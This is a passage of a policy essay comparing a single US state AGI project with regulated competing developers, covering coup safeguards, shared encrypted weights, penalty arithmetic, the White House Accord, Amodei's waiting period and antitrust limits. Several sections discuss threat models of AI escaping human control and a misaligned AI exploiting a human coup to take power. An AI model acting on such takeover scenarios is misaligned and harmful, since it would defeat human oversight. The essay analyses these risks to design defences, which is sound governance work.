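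Employees might still be afraid to use the reporting channel, because agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite their own rules. The legal protection is also uncertain. Contractors who report a danger have to show that it is "substantial and specific", which would be hard when experts disagree about whether an AI will escape control. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. To help against a coup, the channel would also need a secure route to Congress or a court, since a panel inside the project can do little about a plot by its own superiors.

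Limits on automated research deserve more attention. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI agents made the research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A project that fell behind on review would have to slow down or let the agents review one another. Keeping enough human reviewers would help prevent loss of control, and it would also keep people in the project who could recognize a suspicious order.

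### A project that only trains models

Another way to limit a state project's power is to give it less to do. A comment beneath Forethought's essay works out the suggestion that a project should do only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data:

- The project trains the basic models, tests them for catastrophic risks and builds AI agents to help with its own research. It may not do anything else.
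- More than five private companies receive the models, adapt them to different uses and compete to sell them. They also test for the risks of each particular use.

The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public, and Forethought would consider barring it from lobbying, buying advertisements and investing in media companies. The AI companies would employ experts who knew the models well and had reason to expose any faults. Only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, so there would be no domestic race to do so.

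The weakest part of the plan is that the project would keep its best models and its research agents, the systems a plotter would most want. How far companies lagged behind the project would depend on how the law defined the gap. Suppose effective computing power, which counts improvements in methods as well as hardware, grows tenfold a year. If a company received each model six months late, its latest model would have been trained with about a third as much effective computing power as the project's newest. But if AI agents sped up research until the growth was tenfold a month, the same delay would reduce that share to a millionth. It would be better to limit the gap in capability rather than time, for example by making the project share any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing power of its best.

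The companies might also keep racing. Developers now get much of a model's ability from training after pre-training, such as long practice on programming and mathematics problems. If companies could do unlimited further training, they could compete to build dangerous systems from the same base model. If the project banned this training, they could do little more than sell the project's model. Congress would have to set a limit between these extremes and keep adjusting it. Keeping nearly the best weights on five more sets of computers would also give foreign spies five more places to steal them.

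### Which safeguards could the government not revoke?

Forethought's main objection to all these designs is that the limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals, but a state monopoly that stops would only be breaking a rule. The people bound by that rule might be able to change it, and Forethought asks what would make a project obey it after becoming enormously powerful.

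Recent American experience makes this a serious objection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause. An AGI project's inspector and board would be at least as vulnerable, and a court ruling eight months later might come too late to help.

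An ordinary rule can still be valuable. A president who wanted to dismiss the board would have to do so openly, which would warn Congress, the courts and the project's staff in time to react. Rules are also enough to restrain a director who is careless rather than treacherous. But a safeguard against a president who is trying to seize power must keep working after the president withdraws permission for it.

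Weights that private companies already hold meet this test fairly well. The project could refuse to send new models, but to take back the old ones it would have to raid several companies at once. The protection these weights offer would weaken with time. If the project's effective computing power grew tenfold a year and the companies began with a tenth as much, they would have about a hundredth as much after a year without new models. If AI progress were very fast, the companies' models would remain a useful defense for only weeks.

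Dividing the weights among several holders could be a stronger safeguard. In the international project that Forethought describes, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use a model. Within the United States, Congress and a court could each hold part of an encryption key, so the president could not run the model without them. This would work only if nobody had an unencrypted copy, which would be hard to ensure while the project was using the model every day. A president could also send soldiers to take the keys, though he would need soldiers willing to do it.

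Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup, as *AI-enabled coups* recommends. Such a model would still refuse after the president dismissed the board. He would have to find people or AI agents willing to retrain it, which is why the pause rules and the size of the human staff matter. A thousand researchers who can stop a training run are hard to corrupt, though a president could fire them once AI could do their work.

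The safeguard most likely to last is a second developer with its own models, staff and data centers, because it could keep improving its AI even if the first stopped cooperating. But the two developers could race each other, which a single project was meant to prevent. Forethought's idea of a well-designed monopoly may therefore be easiest to trust while the monopoly has the least power.

### Loss of control or dictatorship

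Choosing between one AGI project and several means weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging the projects would reduce the chance of losing control by a fifth but, if people did keep control, would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 percent to 10 percent. The table shows how bad a dictatorship would have to be, compared with loss of control, for the merger to do more harm than good.

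| Chance of losing control without a merger | Reduction from the merger | Added chance of dictatorship | Merger worthwhile if dictatorship is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 7.4 points | 0.27 times as bad |
| 30% | 6 points | 6.2 points | 0.97 times as bad |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 2 times as bad |
| 80% | 16 points | 3.2 points | 5 times as bad |

State control adds less to the chance of dictatorship when people are more likely to lose control of AI, because nobody can use AI to rule a country once it has stopped obeying people.

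Safeguards can change the answer substantially. In the first row, if a strong board and shared weights cut a single project's risk of dictatorship from 10 to 5 percent, the threshold would rise from 0.27 to 0.71. A merger that didn't reduce the chance of losing control would not be worthwhile in any row. That could happen if the merger provoked China to race harder, or if the director used the lead to go faster.

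People also disagree about whether a dictatorship would be better than losing control to AI. One reader of Forethought's essay would prefer almost any group of humans in charge. Forethought answered that this was not obviously right, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. A dictatorship enforced by AI might also be harder to end than past ones, which usually ended when the ruler died or the army changed sides. If the army and police were AI systems, there would be no soldiers who could change sides, and the systems could go on enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

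The two risks are also connected. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI was misaligned, a human coup could give it the opportunity to take power itself. The table leaves this out, so it probably makes a single project look somewhat safer than it would be.

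Preferring a single project makes sense only if developers are fairly likely to lose control of AI, a merger would make this much less likely, and a dictatorship would not be far worse. The case is stronger if the president and the director would obey the board even when they badly wanted to ignore it. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed has more reason to fear the people who would command an obedient AI, and should want several developers. Someone who is very worried about loss of control should also want several developers if they expect a state project to race China as recklessly as the companies would have.

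## Could binding rules give the same coordination without state control?

Congress could make every American developer wait for the same safety tests without owning or merging any of them. The companies would keep their own models and staff, so they could still check one another and refuse improper orders, and none would lose ground to an American rival by waiting. If such a law worked, the case for a single state project would be much weaker. It would need:

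1. a common limit on what developers may train or release, or on how soon they may do it
2. a way to detect breaches
3. a penalty larger than the gain from cheating
4. coverage of foreign developers, who could otherwise take the lead while everyone else waited

The director of a single project can achieve the first three fairly easily by setting the limit, inspecting the computers and dismissing anyone who cheats. A regulator has to achieve the same three among companies that would each gain by breaking the rules.

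### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking the limit, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and it pays a penalty *F* if caught. Cheating earns it *G* − *pF* on average, so the penalty deters it only if *pF* is greater than *G*. For example, if training a model early is worth $2 billion and the chance of detection is 40 percent, the penalty must exceed $2 billion / 0.4, or $5 billion.

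For a company with $100 billion in yearly sales, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent is $3 billion. If cheating earns the company $2 billion and carries a 40 percent chance of that fine, the expected fine is $1.2 billion, so the company still comes out $800 million ahead on average. If inspectors caught 90 percent of breaches, any fine above about $2.2 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average.

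Taking away the gain also helps. If the company lost its $2 billion whenever inspectors caught it, it would have a 60 percent chance of keeping $2 billion and a 40 percent chance of paying $3 billion. It would break even on average, so the EU's maximum fine would be just about enough to deter it. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which would take back part of the gain.

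Some gains are too large for any realistic fine to deter. If a head start raised a developer's chance of winning a $2 trillion market by 5 percentage points, it would be worth $100 billion, and the penalty would have to exceed $250 billion. Few companies could pay that, and any government would be reluctant to bankrupt one of its best developers during a race with China. A fine would also come too late if the model had already escaped control. Rules strong enough to end the race would therefore probably have to let a regulator stop a training run before it finished.

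### Which rules are binding

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law that limited the training of frontier models. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would not deter a developer that stood to gain $2 billion from a violation, even if it were certain to be caught.

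Three federal proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the EU's act and the year's main voluntary measures and proposals.

| Instrument | Status | Common limit | Detection | Penalty | Foreign developers |
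|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Safety duties, but no limit on pace | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to 3% of sales, or loss of the market | Those that sell in Europe |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | Outside auditors | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No binding safety standards | Federal evaluations | Blocked models | American market at most |
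| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Federal evaluations | Blocked models | American market at most |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocked models, and liability for harm to others | American market at most |
| Amodei's November plan | One executive's proposal | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Evaluators inside companies | Blocked training runs | Talks with China and export controls |
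| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees' open letter | None yet | Asks for new tools | None | Asks for an international effort |

The main requirement of Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is approval before release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it for its own research. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, companies would know that the government could block a model but not what standard the model had to meet.

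The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the first three needs, but most of its measures would only take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in April 2027, they would begin in October 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence that year.

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

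### The Accord and the employees' letter

Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

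The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aimed to hold the first committee meetings by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

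The Accord meets only one of the requirements for ending a race, detection, and meets it weakly. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. Because the standards due in January are mainly about keeping models from entering other people's systems, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports, a company could meet them in full and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

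The Accord may be more useful as preparation for binding rules. An auditor who has spent a year inside a company will know where to look for breaches, and Congress could later make the audits compulsory. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", as Basu reports, and Dario Amodei signed it as "a start".

The employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was also about preparation. It asked for tools and did not propose a limit. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this groundwork has to come early, because governments and companies that wait will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. That is a good argument for working on detection first. Congress can write a limit in weeks if it is frightened enough, but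 engineers may need years to find reliable ways to check what a data center is doing.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a much stronger set of rules on 30 November. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants Congress to slow the companies down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the main parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would check for dangerous abilities and signs of loss of control. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do. An agency could stop a training run if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

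The most unusual part is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. A common wait would not change the order of the race, since two companies a month apart would still be a month apart if both waited 75 days.

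How much time this would provide depends on how many generations remain. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, considers a case with six more generations of Claude after rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the proposed law would provide roughly the time he thinks is necessary. In Gan's illustrative model, however, a delay of at most 12 months still leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe. The real delay would also be shorter than the waits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

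Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that this is so inadequate it leaves him almost speechless. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports, which is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei will accept a 90-day wait if his competitors have to accept it too. The gap between that and 14 days is roughly what one would expect if rivalry limits how cautious a company can be.

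A breach of the waiting period would be harder to detect than a breach of a limit on training. A large training run occupies a data center for weeks, but a breach of the waiting period might involve only a few hundred researchers asking the new model for help. Evaluators would need to see internal records of how staff use each model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. That may well be true of the waiting period too if evaluators have the kind of access a bank examiner has, though a company could still hide a small team.

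On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they proposed no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

### Developers in other countries

The waiting period would use up the American lead if China did not adopt it. Suppose the best Chinese developer is seven months behind, as Hallard estimated in early 2026, and both countries otherwise advance at the same rate. China would catch up during the third wait if each lasted 90 days, or during the fourth if each lasted 60. Amodei would try to prevent this by keeping advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement with its government. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

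A country can also make rules for anyone who sells in its market. A Chinese company that wanted European customers would have to obey the AI Act, and Congress could bar foreign models whose developers had not observed an American waiting period. Such rules would give some foreign companies a reason to comply, but they would do little about a developer that gave its weights away or worked mainly for the Chinese state.

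Diplomacy has not yet produced binding international rules. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, the participating governments agreed that no state or company could manage all the risks alone, but a declaration of this kind does not limit anyone's training. This year all G20 members, including China, also endorsed a non-binding American framework that favors light regulation and discourages new regulators. A single American project would not restrain foreign rivals either, so this is a weakness of rules only in comparison with an international agreement.

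### Why the companies cannot simply agree

In September, after Amodei first called for a slowdown, David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026) agreed with him in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Each company can slow down on its own without permission, but acting together raises legal problems.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back better models for six months, their customers would be left with older ones, and the agreement would look a lot like a cartel limiting production. Executives in a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled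 and promised not to agree to such delays.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. A judge might be more willing to allow a short pause for a specific safety problem, and companies can legally share a good deal of safety research or lobby together for a law. But few company lawyers would approve an open-ended agreement to slow down. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

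Oddly, European law could punish a company more for agreeing with rivals to slow down than for breaking the AI Act's rules on frontier models. The Commission can fine a cartel's members up to 10 percent of their yearly sales, so a company with $100 billion in sales could in theory pay $10 billion for an illegal agreement, but at most $3 billion for breaking the Act's rules.

Congress could remove the antitrust risk with an exemption. The Defense Production Act already contains one, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general first has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and Trump's attorney general would probably be reluctant to make that finding for a slowdown the president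 opposes.

An antitrust exemption for AI would need to cover joint delays in training, release and internal use, and the information companies exchange to check on one another. It should leave out prices, wages and the division of customers, and it should expire unless Congress renews it. It would also have to block private lawsuits and claims under state law, or a single customer could still sue the companies.

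Even then, each company could gain by breaking the agreement. A binding legal limit avoids both problems, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with one another, and a regulator can punish any company that cheats.

### Capture and delay

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a large company is helping to write rules that will keep smaller ones out.

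An earlier bill that Anthropic drafted would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks objected in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). This is a fair objection to a fixed number. As chips get cheaper, more startups will train models above the threshold that are no longer near the frontier, while better training methods will let others build dangerous models below it. The capability thresholds in Amodei's November plan would avoid both errors if the tests behind them are reliable.

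Anthropic's motives are also open to suspicion. According to Axios, in June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The call came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Scientific American reported that skeptics saw such announcements as a business strategy. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November essay, so investors evidently did not expect it to cost the company much. But a company can profit from a rule that also makes AI safer, and a 90-day wait would delay Anthropic's best models before it affected any startup.

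People who fear loss of control should worry more about the opposite kind of capture, in which companies persuade a regulator to do too little. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's October draft, which had leaked, would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The regulator would also depend on the companies for much of its information, and its staff could earn far more by joining them.

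One protection is to avoid relying on a single regulator, so that California could still act if the companies captured the federal agency. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards, with companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

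Regulators can also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson acknowledged in September that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. Aschenbrenner's project would have an advantage here because its director could change the safety rules overnight.

Much of that advantage, though, comes from the authority to act quickly, and a regulator can have that authority too. The Commerce Department stopped public access to two Anthropic models with one letter in June. If Congress gave an agency standing power to suspend training and let it update the thresholds without a new law each time, the agency could probably act about as fast as a project director. It would still need experts good enough to know when to act.

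### When a power to block training becomes government control

Parekh thinks Amodei's plan amounts to "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. If government control means the power to decide what developers train, release or stop, an agency with this power already has some control. Anyone who wants rules strong enough to end the race therefore has to accept some government control.

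Stopping a training run that fails a known test is very different from deciding which runs may go ahead. Aviation officials can refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft, but they do not choose which aircraft Boeing designs, and Boeing can read the requirements beforehand. A power to block training becomes full government control when officials can refuse a run that meets every published standard. Companies then need the officials' goodwill as well as a safe model, and a president could demand other things in return for approval, such as military terms that a company would otherwise reject or a model that favors his party.

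Current practice is uncomfortably close to that line. The June order set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models, but in September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework behind it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A company that wanted to cooperate had no public standard to cite if officials treated it unfairly.

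A limit on how fast capabilities may grow, like the one the SAFE AI Act would permit, is a harder case because it could apply equally to everyone and still let the state decide how fast AI advances, which is the most important decision in a race. Companies would still control their weights, their staff and what they built within the limit, but the rule would deliberately stop them from getting ahead by hurrying.

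Congress could keep such a power from turning into control over individual companies by requiring the agency to publish its tests, give written reasons for each refusal and defend them before a judge within days. If the agency blocked Anthropic and approved OpenAI on the same results, the judge could compare the two files. The run would stay stopped until the judge ruled, so an unfair refusal would delay a company somewhat, but a dangerous model would not be trained during the dispute.
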